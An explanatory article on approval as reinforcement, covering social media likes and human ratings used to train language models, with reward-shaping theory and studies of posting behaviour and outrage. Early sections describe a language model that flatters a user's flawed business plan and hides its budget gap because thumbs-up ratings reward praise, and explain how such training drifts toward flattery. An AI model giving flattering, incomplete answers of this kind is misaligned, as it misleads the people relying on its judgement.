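# Human approval as reinforcement for people and for AI models

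## What does it mean for approval to act as reinforcement?

Approval acts as reinforcement when it makes the behaviour that earned it more likely to happen again. Psychologists have studied reinforcement in animals and people since the first half of the twentieth century. AI developers now do something similar when they collect people's judgements of a language model's answers and use them to train the model further. Social media users and language models both adjust to approval, at least in part, and both could learn to say what people like to hear. People also read what the models write, so people and models can change each other's behaviour.

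Suppose Nora usually posts photographs of her town and gets about ten likes for each. One day she posts a joke about her commute and gets thirty. Over the next month she posts more jokes. Now suppose Omar shows a language model a business plan with an obvious gap in its budget. The model praises the plan and doesn't mention the gap, and Omar clicks the thumbs-up. The company that makes the model combines his rating with many others and uses them to train the next version, usually by first training a second model to predict such ratings. The next version praises business plans a little more readily.

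Nora's likes and Omar's thumbs-up are both approval signals, which are positive or negative marks that a person gives to a post or an answer. Downvotes and choices between two answers shown side by side are also approval signals.

### Reward, expectation and policy

A reward is a consequence of behaviour that affects the learner's later behaviour. In a mathematical model it is a number, such as 30 for thirty likes, or 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a person or a model produces each possible behaviour in a given situation. Textbook definitions are often simpler. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture, defines a policy as a rule that picks one action for each state, but neither Nora nor a language model always does the same thing in the same situation. The reward prediction error is the reward received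 minus the reward expected. *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, a blog post about research on Instagram, compares it to the blogger's disappointment when a photograph got fewer likes than he had hoped for.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Nora expects 10 likes from a joke and gets 30, so the prediction error is 20. Say that she corrects her expectation by a tenth of each error. Her new expectation is

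10 + 0.1 × (30 − 10) = 12.

Suppose also that her policy depends on the gap between the likes she expects from jokes and from photographs, and that the odds of her posting a joke rather than a photograph are e raised to a fifth of that gap. While she expected 10 likes from either, she posted each half the time. Now that she expects 12 from jokes, the gap is 2 and the odds are about 1.5 to 1, so the probability of a joke rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This rise is the reinforcement. If her next joke gets 8 likes, the error is −4, her expectation falls to 11.6, and the probability of a joke falls to about 58 per cent. The 8 likes make another joke less likely because they are fewer than she expected.

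Omar's click works the same way. If answers about business plans get a thumbs-up six times in ten, the expected reward is 0.6, so his click, which counts as 1, gives a positive error of 0.4. Training on it makes praise more likely.

Approval might reinforce when people post, what they post, or both. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) models only when they post. The policy in its model is a threshold that sets how long a person waits before posting again, and the prediction error takes account of the effort of posting and the likes forgone by waiting. In an experiment, people posted memes faster when likes were plentiful. Likes might therefore make Nora post sooner, but the finding leaves open whether they would lead her to post jokes instead of photographs.

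Reinforcement is defined by its effect on behaviour, so only evidence can show whether a like reinforces or a downvote deters. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) found that users contributed more, and more often, after negative feedback than after positive feedback.

### Three things a like can do

In his 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*, the psychologist Skinner listed attention, approval and affection among the important human reinforcers, and warned that behaviour which wins them may come to dominate what a person does. He also held that a reinforcer must follow the behaviour almost at once, since a delay of one second greatly weakens the effect. Likes come minutes or hours after a post, which would be far too late for training a dog. But the person who posted can see which post each like belongs to, and Lindström and colleagues point out that the relation they borrow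 from animal research, between the rate of reward and the rate of responding, is not tied to any particular timescale.

A like also carries information. Nora may learn from thirty likes that her followers enjoy jokes. *Beyond Likes* (2025) describes feedback as helping users adjust their posts to the norms of a community. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, base a theory of praise and blame on the idea that feedback is informative. They distinguish reward, which is a feature of an experience, from value, which is the learner's estimate of the future rewards an action leads to. Praise could be a reward in itself, or it could be a message about value. In one of their examples, a student called Allen writes short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, though he does not care for such sentences at first. Later the mentor stops reading his work, and Allen keeps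 writing clearly because he has come to find it satisfying.

If praise were only a reward, Allen's habit should fade once the praise stopped, as Skinner's dogs gave up a trick when the trainer stopped rewarding it. So one way to tell the two roles apart is to withdraw the approval and see whether the habit persists. This test is rough, because habits can take a long time to fade, and Allen is an illustration, not an experimental subject. But Ho, Cushman and colleagues found some evidence from the teacher's side by testing both accounts against how people reward and punish a learner. Their result is the title of their paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

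Human ratings of a language model's responses serve first as information and then as a reward. Developers use the ratings to estimate what people prefer, then train the model to score as highly as it can on that estimate.

Likes can also have an effect without anyone learning, because platforms commonly show well-liked posts to more people. If a platform shows jokes ten times as widely as photographs, its users will see mostly jokes even if everyone posts as before. Some users may then start joking because everyone else seems to. This is norm learning, in which people adjust to what they see others do, whatever feedback they get themselves. In practice, norm learning and reinforcement occur together. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval, acting as reinforcement and punishment, start the spread of a norm through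 a group. An increase in jokes across a platform is still weak evidence that likes reinforced anyone's joking, because wider display and norm learning could also produce it. Approval can similarly change which language model people use without training either version, when a company compares two versions by their ratings and gives everyone the one that people liked better.

### Two meanings of "shaping"

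Writers on both people and machines say that feedback "shapes" behaviour, and the word has two technical meanings that are easy to run together.

*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word "shaping" to an article by Skinner and defines it as the selective reinforcement of closer and closer approximations to a target. The standard for a reward rises as training goes on. A beginner can teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose this way in about five minutes. Skinner advised rewarding any movement at first, then only turns toward the cupboard, then only steps that bring the dog nearer, and finally only movements of the nose toward the handle.

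Nobody has to intend this. Skinner describes a busy mother who answers her child only when the child raises its voice. She gets used to the new level and then responds only to something louder, which trains the child to shout. Nora's followers could do the same to her if they tire of mild jokes and save their likes for sharper ones. People who train software also seem to move the standard. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), their feedback depends on how the program currently behaves, and one useful strategy is to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and penalise it once it no longer is.

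In computer science, "reward shaping" means adding an extra reward, F, to the reward for the task itself, R, so that a program learns faster. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the technique back to Skinner, but the technique doesn't require a rising standard. It does require the programmer to keep judging the result by R alone. Adding F can change which policy is best. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so the bicycle can gain points indefinitely by moving back and forth without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998, in which their simulated bicycle, which they had rewarded for heading toward the goal, rode in circles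 around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can stand for how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to a new state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bicycle now gains points for approaching the goal and loses them again for moving away, so a round trip brings no profit.

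The proof is short. Over two moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the state in between cancels. Over T moves, every intermediate potential cancels in the same way, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the part that depends on the final state shrinks to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, Bahrpeyma notes, the designer can get the same result by setting the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the highest total.

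Approval for particular content is another kind. Suppose a candid answer to Omar is worth 10 by the standard of the task and a flattering answer is worth 7. If a thumbs-up adds 5 points and only flattery earns it, flattery wins by 12 to 10. With a bonus of 2 points, candour would still win by 10 to 9. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer whose accumulated rewards for getting the ball outweigh the reward for scoring. Omar's thumbs-up cannot have the safe form, whatever potentials are chosen. If the exchange ends with the answer, the end state has potential zero, so the formula gives −Φ(s) for either answer, where s is the question he asked, but the thumbs-up rewards only the flattering one.

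The problem is worse for language models because, as Bahrpeyma points out, training on human ratings normally replaces the task reward with a learned estimate of approval instead of adding approval to it. That leaves no R for the theorem to apply to. Nora is better off in this respect if she still has her own reasons for posting and likes only add to them.

### Drift without seeking

Approval drift is a shift of behaviour toward whatever wins approval that sacrifices accuracy or what the speaker would otherwise have said. If Nora learns from likes to write clearer captions for the same photographs, that is not drift, because nothing has been lost. Approval-seeking means having approval as an aim, and drift does not establish that.

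Suppose a program has two stock replies to a business plan, one that praises it and one that warns about costs. The program starts with equal weights on both, chooses between them in proportion to their weights, and adds a little weight to a reply whenever that reply gets a thumbs-up. If eight users in ten approve of praise and five in ten approve of a warning, the program will come to praise nearly every plan, sound or not, which is approval drift. The program contains only two numbers and a rule for changing them. It has no representation of users or of approval, and nothing in it could count as wanting to be liked.

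Psychologists observed the same thing in animals long ago. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* gives the example of Edward Thorndike's cats, which learned to open a puzzle box for a piece of fish. They gradually got faster, and Thorndike concluded that the learning was blind and automatic. He and Skinner both thought that the link between response and reward selected the behavior, without the animal having to select it.

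People and language models are far more complicated than a pair of weights, so either might seek approval as well. One way to find out is to change what wins approval and announce the change beforehand. If Nora joins a forum whose members like only gardening tips, and she wants likes above all, she should switch to gardening tips with her first post. If likes have merely built up a habit, she will go on joking until a few jokes get no likes. The test is harder to interpret with a language model, which may turn harsh when told that a user enjoys harsh criticism simply because it takes the remark as an instruction. For people, a good statistical fit between likes and posting does not settle the question, and Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave room for other motives, such as self-expression. A person can also seek approval without drifting, as when a doctor craves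 the respect of colleagues who respect only correct diagnoses.

### Four links between people and models

Approval can affect both people and models, and its effects can spread from one to the other, whether or not anyone is seeking it. Likes may change what people post and how often, and ratings change how models answer. Those answers may in turn change readers' views and tastes. Omar, for example, may leave surer of his budget and, after some months of praise, start to find plain criticism rude. His ratings may then change too, if he gives a thumbs-down to the candid answer he would once have welcomed.

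People's ratings shape a model's answers, which can shift people's tastes and therefore their later ratings. This loop closes only if the people whose tastes have shifted also supply the ratings used in training. A developer could largely break it by taking ratings from paid assessors with little exposure to the model. Researchers have mostly measured one link at a time, so any claim about the whole loop has to be based on separate studies. Likes on social media are outside this loop, but researchers have studied them for longer, and they show how approval affects people, whose motives are at least familiar.

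## Do likes change how often people post?

Likes probably make people post a little sooner, mainly people who don't already post out of habit. Most of the evidence concerns posting latency, the time between a person's consecutive posts. If likes reinforce posting, people should wait less when their posts get many likes and longer when they get few. Psychologists already had a mathematical theory of such waits, because a rat deciding when to press a lever again faces much the same decision.

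### The price of waiting

In many animal experiments a rat can press a lever whenever it wants, and some of the presses bring food. The main thing left to the rat is how fast to press. Niv, Daw and Dayan, in *How fast to work*, treated this as a balance between two costs. Pressing quickly takes effort, and they set the effort cost of a press at K/L, where K is a constant, so that halving the wait doubles the cost. Waiting has an opportunity cost, which is the food the rat could have earned in the meantime. If it earns R̄ per unit of time on average, a wait of L costs it R̄ × L. The two costs together come to

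K/L + R̄L,

which is smallest when L = √(K/R̄). A rat that earns more should therefore press faster. This also explains an odd finding, that hungry rats sometimes work harder even when the lever brings only water. Hunger makes food worth more, which raises R̄, and a higher R̄ makes every idle moment more expensive whatever the rat is doing.

We can use the same reasoning to predict how often Nora will post. Suppose each of her posts earns R likes however long she waits. After subtracting effort, she gains R − K/L per post, or (R − K/L)/L per day, which is greatest when L = 2K/R. If K is 10, she does best to post every two days when she gets 10 likes a post, and every day when she gets 20.

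This holds when rewards depend on the number of presses, which psychologists call a ratio schedule. On an interval schedule, the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed. Waiting longer makes the next press more likely to be rewarded, so the best pace is slower. Rats do press more slowly on interval schedules, even when food arrives at the same rate.

In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) proposed that the brain's background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate. A later experiment with human volunteers, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost*, suggests instead that dopamine changes how much effort a reward is worth. The models of posting are based only on behaviour, so they could be right whichever view of dopamine is correct.

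### From levers to posts

Lindström and colleagues treated posting for likes as similar to an animal pressing a lever for food. The user in their model finds a good length of time to wait between posts by trial and error, rather than by calculating the best one.

Before each post, the model picks a wait at random. Lindström and colleagues write this step as

L = e^(P − αR̄)

and describe it as a draw from an exponential distribution with a changing mean, so short waits are common and very long ones rare. P is the posting threshold, and a higher threshold means a longer typical wait. R̄ is the user's running estimate of the average reward rate, in likes per day after effort. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each post changes the estimates. Subtracting αR̄ makes the user slightly quicker whenever likes have been plentiful, before any learning about the wait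 itself.

Once the likes are in, the model computes the prediction error, δ:

δ = R − C/L − R̄L.

Here R is the number of likes and C is the effort posting takes that user. A post is a pleasant surprise only if its likes outweigh that effort plus the likes the user would expect over a wait of that length.

The error then changes the threshold and the estimated reward rate:

new P = P + α × (L − previous L) × δ

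new R̄ = R̄ + α × δ.

Suppose Nora waited three days before one post and two days before the next, which got 30 likes. Let P be 1, R̄ be 4, C be 10 and α be 0.01. Then

δ = 30 − 10/2 − 4 × 2 = 17.

She waited one day less than the time before and her post did better than expected, so her threshold falls by 0.01 × 1 × 17, from 1 to 0.83. Her estimate of the reward rate rises from 4 to 4.17, and the exponent P − αR̄ falls from 0.96 to about 0.79. If her average wait in days is e raised to that power, it falls from about 2.6 to 2.2.

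If she had instead waited one day before the earlier post, the same 30 likes would have raised her threshold by 0.17, because the longer wait would have preceded the success. So likes can raise or lower the threshold, but R̄ rises in both cases, which increases the penalty for all later waiting. Over many posts, a higher rate of likes leads to shorter waits.

### A million posts and an experiment

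Lindström and colleagues fitted this model to 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 users. About half of the users were on Instagram, and the rest were on three forums, for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared it with a model without learning, in which each user's average wait never changes. The learning model fitted better for about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and results were similar for the forums.

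On Instagram, users' waits between posts were about 18 per cent shorter, or about eight hours, when their estimated reward rate (R̄) was high than when it was low. On the forums the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. This is not quite an independent test, because the model that estimates R̄ was fitted to the same users' waits. But two analyses that didn't use the model supported the same conclusion. In all four datasets, past likes and past waits together predicted the next wait better than past waits alone. Posting rates also rose with likes and then levelled off, as animals' response rates do with food.

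Lindström and colleagues sorted the users by their fitted parameters and found four groups. People in one group had such low learning rates that likes hardly affected how often they posted, and the model with a constant pace fitted them much better. People with many Instagram followers also seemed to get less reward from each extra like.

Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether likes cause shorter waits, which posting records cannot establish. They gave 176 people 25 minutes on a simulated platform where they could post memes as often as they wanted. Each meme received a random number of likes, supposedly from other participants. The number was between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, and the order of the halves varied between people. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when they received fewer likes (p = 0.013, meaning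 that a difference at least this large would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time if likes had no effect).

This is the best evidence that likes affect timing at all. Since the likes were random, neither better memes nor a more attentive audience can explain the difference. However, the participants had little else to do for those 25 minutes, whereas Nora has a job and waits days between posts.

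### Reward learning against habit

A model that assumes people post at a constant pace is fairly easy to outperform. Nora might post every day during a holiday and once a week in the winter, for reasons unrelated to likes. A more flexible model could fit those changes better even if it were wrong about their cause. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compares reward learning with stronger alternatives.

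Turner and colleagues used data from people who had filled in a questionnaire about their happiness on a University of Pennsylvania website and given their Twitter names. They kept the 2,696 users who had written at least 80 posts in the year around the questionnaire. They explored the data of 1,138 users, publicly registered their analysis plan, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558. They fitted seven models to each user's data. In each model, the wait between posts is a random draw, and the models differ in how they set its average.

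| Model | What sets the average wait | Do likes matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A constant for each user | No |
| Changing | A smooth curve over time | No |
| Habit | A running average of past waits | No |
| Reward learning | Effort cost divided by expected likes | Yes |
| Reward learning with two rates | The same, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises | Yes |
| Mixture | A weighted average of habit and reward learning | Yes |
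| Mixture with two rates | The same, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises | Yes |

The habit model keeps a habitual wait, H, and moves it toward each new wait:

new H = H + a × (L − H),

where a is the action learning rate. If a is small, H reflects a long stretch of the past. The reward-learning model keeps an expected number of likes, E, and corrects it by a fraction α of each error, as Nora did with her jokes. It then sets the average wait at C/E, so that doubling the expected likes halves the wait, as in the calculation for Nora above. The mixture combines the two, using a habit weight ω between 0 and 1:

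average wait = ωH + (1 − ω) × C/E.

Suppose Nora habitually posts every two days, expects 10 likes, and has a C of 20. The habit and reward-learning parts of the mixture then both give a wait of two days. She posts after exactly two days and gets 30 likes. With a learning rate of 0.1, she now expects 12 likes, so the reward-learning part gives a wait of 20/12, or about 1.67 days. Her habit stays at two days. If her habit weight is 0.5, her average wait falls to 1.83 days, four hours shorter than before. If the weight is 0.9, her average wait falls by only 48 minutes.

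Habit limits the effect of likes, but it can also prolong it. H depends on past waits, whatever caused them, so if a month of many likes leads Nora to post more often, part of the faster pace will persist for a while after the likes stop.

The mixture with two learning rates fitted best in the first sample, and the simpler mixture fitted best in the second, so there is little reason to think that people generally learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Both mixtures also fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. The result held when Turner and colleagues counted retweets instead of likes as the reward.

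### Ruling out models with simulated data

A model can outperform six others and still be poor, so Turner and colleagues looked for a pattern that reward learning should produce and the other models should not. A user who learns from likes should tend to post again sooner after a post that gets more likes than the ones before it. They compared each post's likes with the average of the previous ten and checked whether the wait before the next post was shorter than the previous wait.

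Turner and colleagues had each of the seven models generate an artificial set of waits, using the parameters fitted to each of the 1,558 users in the second sample. They then looked for the pattern in the artificial datasets and the real one. The coefficient measuring the pattern was within 0.002 of zero for the fixed, changing and habit models, and between −0.011 and −0.050 for the four models with reward learning. For the real users, it was −0.031, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.035 to −0.027. The researchers concluded that a model without reward learning cannot be the whole explanation, however well it fits otherwise.

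The effect is statistically significant but very small. A post that beats expectations by one standard deviation is associated with a change of only about 0.03 standard deviations in waiting time. The effect is also nearly three times as large as the one the simpler mixture produced, so the best-fitting model seems to understate how much people learn from likes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not preregister the test.

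The pattern could also arise without any learning. Suppose Nora's followers give her more likes when she hasn't posted for a week. A post after a long silence then gets unusually many likes, and her next wait is shorter only because most of her waits are shorter than a week. None of the seven models lets likes depend on the wait, so the artificial data could not show this effect. Turner and colleagues grant that likes probably do depend on the wait to some extent. They add that shorter waits could instead bring more likes, if a platform's algorithm makes frequent posters more visible. Lindström and colleagues' finding that likes help to predict the next wait is less vulnerable to this problem, because their test takes earlier waits into account.

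### Habitual posters

In the Twitter data, people who posted more often had higher habit weights. They also had lower action learning rates, so how often they posted depended on a longer stretch of their past posting. Their reward learning rates were not detectably different from other people's. Frequent posters may therefore update their expectations of how well their posts will do as quickly as anyone, but those expectations have less influence on when they post.

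Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, had already found something similar without a learning model when they reanalysed Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues had used. Likes led occasional posters to post again sooner but had little effect on frequent posters. Anderson and Wood acknowledge that the analysis is weak in one respect, because frequent posters by definition wait less time between posts, so the measure of habit overlaps with the outcome it is meant to predict.

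Anderson and Wood then tracked 121 Facebook users and their 1,907 posts for a week. Assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes from eight in the morning to eleven at night and recorded new reactions, so the researchers knew which ones had arrived before the next post. They could not tell this from the Instagram archive. They measured habit with a questionnaire about how automatic participants' posting was. Among people with weak habits, about eight more positive reactions to a post were associated with a roughly 29 per cent shorter wait before the next one. There was no clear effect among people with strong habits. When Anderson and Wood measured habit by past posting frequency instead, likes still had less effect on frequent posters, but the effect on infrequent posters was smaller and no longer statistically significant on its own (p = 0.067).

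One result went the other way. When Anderson and Wood added up reactions over the last five posts instead of looking only at the latest, more positive reactions went with longer waits before the next post for everyone. They attribute this to a lack of data, since few participants posted often enough in a week. That may be right, but a running average over several posts is closer to what the learning models use than a single post is, so the test would be worth repeating over a longer period.

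Habitual posters, as measured by the questionnaire, cared more about feedback than other people did, and they were more likely to predict that positive feedback would make them post faster. So a person can want approval without it having much effect on how often they post.

If habits depend on familiar surroundings, changing the surroundings should disrupt them. Anderson and Wood tested this with a Facebook redesign of April 2007, which made friends' posts more prominent and invited users to describe what they were doing. They compared how often 5,319 users posted in the month before and the month after. People who had posted about once a week sped up by around 10 per cent, while people who had posted daily waited about 43 per cent longer between posts, then recovered over the following months. The results support the idea that frequent posting depends on cues, but they don't directly show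 the effect of likes, because Facebook had no like button until 2009, according to The Mental Elf's *Adolescents are more sensitive to social media feedback*, a blog commentary.

### Age, gender and wellbeing

Turner and colleagues found that habit weights were slightly higher in older users than in younger ones, and in men than in women, so younger people and women adjusted their pace more to likes. The correlation between age and habit weight was about 0.06. The difference between men and women was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. They had registered that test in advance, but the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

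Turner and colleagues found no link between wellbeing and any of the parameters they tested. In the first sample, wellbeing seemed to have a curved relationship with habit weight and with the action learning rate, but neither curve appeared in the second sample. The questionnaire mostly measures positive feelings, and they say they cannot tell whether there is no link or their study was unable to detect one.

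da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, looked at age in three studies. For the first they fitted the model of Lindström and colleagues to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44 per cent higher, which sounds like a lot. But learning rates vary so much within each group that the difference amounts to only 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52 times in 100.

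Individual learning rates are also hard to measure. Before their main analysis, da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates and tried to recover those rates from the simulated posts. The correlation between true and recovered rates was only 0.18. Averaging over thousands of people can still reveal a difference between groups, as it did in the simulation. But an estimate for one person is unreliable, at least with about 70 posts, the typical number for a simulated user. This is also a reason for some caution about the four groups of users that Lindström and colleagues found with the same model, although the Instagram users in that study had posted far more, 418 times on average.

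The adolescents got about twice as many likes per post as the adults but waited longer between posts, 2.2 days compared with 1.3. This is consistent with the model, which describes how one person's pace changes with that person's likes. Comparing people who get many likes with people who get few would therefore be a bad way to test it.

The second study was an experiment with 92 adolescents and 102 adults, who posted memes on a simulated platform for 14 minutes. Their memes had 28 to 34 likes for the first seven minutes and 6 to 18 for the next seven. When the likes dropped, the adolescents' mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the adults' by about 3. But the drop in likes did not detectably change how long either group waited between posts.

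This null result matters because it comes from the same research tradition as the positive one. Differences between the two experiments might explain it. Everyone in the later experiment had the half with more likes first, so any effect of likes was mixed up with boredom, practice and whatever else changes over 14 minutes. If people speed up as they get used to a task, that could have hidden a slowdown from losing likes. Many participants also posted fewer than ten times, which left little to measure. The later experiment therefore fails to confirm the earlier finding under conditions where the model predicts an effect, but it does not refute it. It also suggests that likes can affect how people feel without affecting when they post, or at least that feelings change first.

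In the third study, 96 people aged 18 to 24 supplied their Instagram histories and had brain scans. Their fitted learning rates were related to the volume of several brain regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. This analysis was exploratory, and the sample is too small to generalise from, according to The Mental Elf. The analysis also relied on individual learning rates, which were difficult to recover in the simulations.

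### What posting records can show

Records of real posting cover years of people's lives, which no experiment on a simulated platform can do, but likes and posting can rise together for other reasons. If Nora goes to Iceland, she'll post more often because she has more to photograph, and her followers will like those photographs more than the ones of her town. The learning model would fit this part of her history well even if she never looked at her likes. Turner and colleagues' habit model partly guards against this error because it can fit a change in how often she posts without using likes, but it cannot rule out that a trip affected both her posting and her likes.

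Another problem, which Anderson and Wood point out, is that the Instagram archive records how many likes each post got but not when they arrived. Some of the likes that supposedly made Nora post again may have come after she had already done so. Turner and colleagues merged posts made within five minutes of each other partly for this reason, which helps with the worst cases.

Experiments avoid these problems, and so far one has found an effect on timing and one has not. Together with the records from several platforms, which mostly agree in direction, these results make it likely that likes speed up posting for some people. The size of the effect in ordinary life is much less certain. The 18 per cent from Instagram and the 10.9 per cent from the experiment cannot be compared directly, because the first compares periods of weeks or months reconstructed by a model and the second compares halves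 of a 25-minute session. A better test would measure people's posting habits and then vary the likes they see on a real platform for several months.

Even a perfect test of this kind would concern only the pace of posting. Guitart-Masip, Beierholm and colleagues distinguish two questions about behaviour, what to do and how vigorously to do it. In the model of Niv and colleagues, the rat chooses both an action, such as pressing the lever, checking for food or grooming, and how fast to do it. The models of posting have only one action. If Nora replaced all her photographs with jokes, but posted at the same times and got the same likes, both models would make the same predictions about her, because neither has a variable for what she posts.

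## Do likes change what people say?

Likes probably change what some people say, but most of the effects researchers have found are small, and their findings conflict more than those on timing do. Nora may have learned from her thirty likes to post more jokes. But a rail strike may also have given her more to joke about, or she may have joined a comedy forum or copied friends who had started joking. To show that likes changed her posts, researchers have to rule out these other explanations. They can call the change approval drift only if they also show that she gave something up for the likes.

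### Outrage on Twitter

Posts that express moral outrage tend to get many likes and shares, so outrage is a natural place to look for an effect. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, counted a tweet as expressing outrage if its writer reacted to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. Annotators trained in this definition labelled 26,000 tweets about five public controversies, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled about 75 per cent of tweets correctly. That is too inaccurate for judging a single tweet, but the classifier agreed with expert annotators about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and random errors matter less in averages over millions of tweets.

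They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The rest had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane, a less partisan subject. Brady and colleagues tested whether users expressed more outrage on the day after their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares. They adjusted for how much each person tweeted, their number of followers, the feedback on their other tweets, and their outrage over the previous week.

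When the feedback on their outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Someone who writes one outraged tweet a day would write one extra every five to seven weeks if the feedback stayed at double its usual level. Brady and colleagues point out that a politician's likes can far more than double, and that small effects could build up over time and across a network, though they did not measure any build-up.

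They also looked for a prediction error by comparing each day's feedback with the average of the week before. Users in both groups expressed more outrage the day after they got better feedback than usual. Worse feedback than usual had no consistent effect, perhaps because people notice likes more easily than their absence. Feedback also had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have already learned what their followers like, or their way of tweeting may have become a habit.

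News could produce part of this pattern. While a scandal is growing, outrage posted on Tuesday gets more likes, and there is more to be outraged about on Wednesday. Brady and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for events that affect everyone on a given day, but that adjustment would not account for a story that matters only to one person's followers.

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) found in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* that incivility in tweets by members of Congress rose by 23 per cent in a decade. They attribute the rise partly to politicians becoming less civil after positive feedback. However, one of the researchers says in Newswise's *American politicians have become less civil on Twitter over time* that uncivil tweets probably get many likes because they are heavily retweeted and so reach more readers. Politicians who learn from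 those likes may therefore be learning to write tweets that spread, even if most readers dislike them.

### Learning from the feed

Brady and colleagues also estimated the political positions of more than 27 million accounts that the users followed or that followed them. People in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and feedback had less effect on how much they expressed. The researchers explain this by norm learning, in which someone who sees outrage all over the feed already knows it is acceptable there and has less to learn from likes. But outraged people may also choose extreme networks, and the researchers had to use a network's extremity as a stand-in for the amount of outrage in it.

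They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 political tweets from a network they had supposedly just joined. Some saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the others saw none. Each participant then chose 30 times between sharing an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both groups.

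On their first choice, before receiving any likes, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage by about 5 to 1, while people who had seen the neutral feed favoured neutral tweets by 1.7 to 1. The odds of choosing outrage then rose by about 10 per cent per choice in the neutral-feed group and about 4 per cent in the outraged-feed group. If those rates held for the whole session, the neutral-feed group would end up choosing outrage about 90 per cent of the time and the outraged-feed group about 94 per cent. The outraged-feed group may have responded less to likes because they had already learned from the feed most of what they could learn from likes. In the second experiment, people got more likes for choosing the kind of tweet their feed had shown, and feedback again had less effect on those who had seen the outraged feed.

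This plausibly explains why feedback matters less in extreme networks, but it doesn't mean that norms are always the stronger influence. The participants had a bonus that depended on their likes, and they chose between tweets that other people had written. All the participants were liberal, and the tweets expressed liberal views. The experiments show that people can learn from likes which tweets will do well, but not whether likes would change what people write themselves when there is no bonus.

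### Likes without dislikes

What people learn also depends on which reactions they can see. On Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, users can see how many people liked a post but not how many disliked it. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) uses a learning model to examine how this affects the opinions people express.

The poster in the model chooses among five positions on an issue, where 1 and 5 are the opposite extremes. Fifty contacts are spread evenly over the same positions. A contact at the same position as a message feels an urge to like it with probability 0.9, and this probability is divided by e (about 2.7) for each step between them. The probability of an urge to dislike the message rises from zero at the same position to 0.9 at the opposite extreme. A contact who feels both urges does not react. With these numbers,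 messages get the following reactions on average.

| Message | Likes, when only likes are possible | Likes, when both are possible | Dislikes, when both are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (position 3) | 18.1 | 17.6 | 2.3 |
| Leaning to one side (2 or 4) | 17.3 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Extreme (1 or 5) | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.0 |

The poster adds half a point to a message's score for each like and subtracts half a point for each dislike. It keeps an estimated score for each position and moves that estimate halfway toward each new score. The odds of choosing one position over another are e raised to 0.3 times the gap between their estimates. This is the same kind of rule as for Nora's jokes and photographs.

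When only likes are possible, a moderate message gets about 4 more likes than an extreme one, a lead of 2 points. A poster that has learned these averages will choose the moderate position about 1.8 times as often as either extreme. Allowing dislikes widens the lead to 7.4 points because they fall mostly on extreme messages, which get almost as many dislikes as likes. The poster will then choose the moderate position about nine times as often as either extreme.

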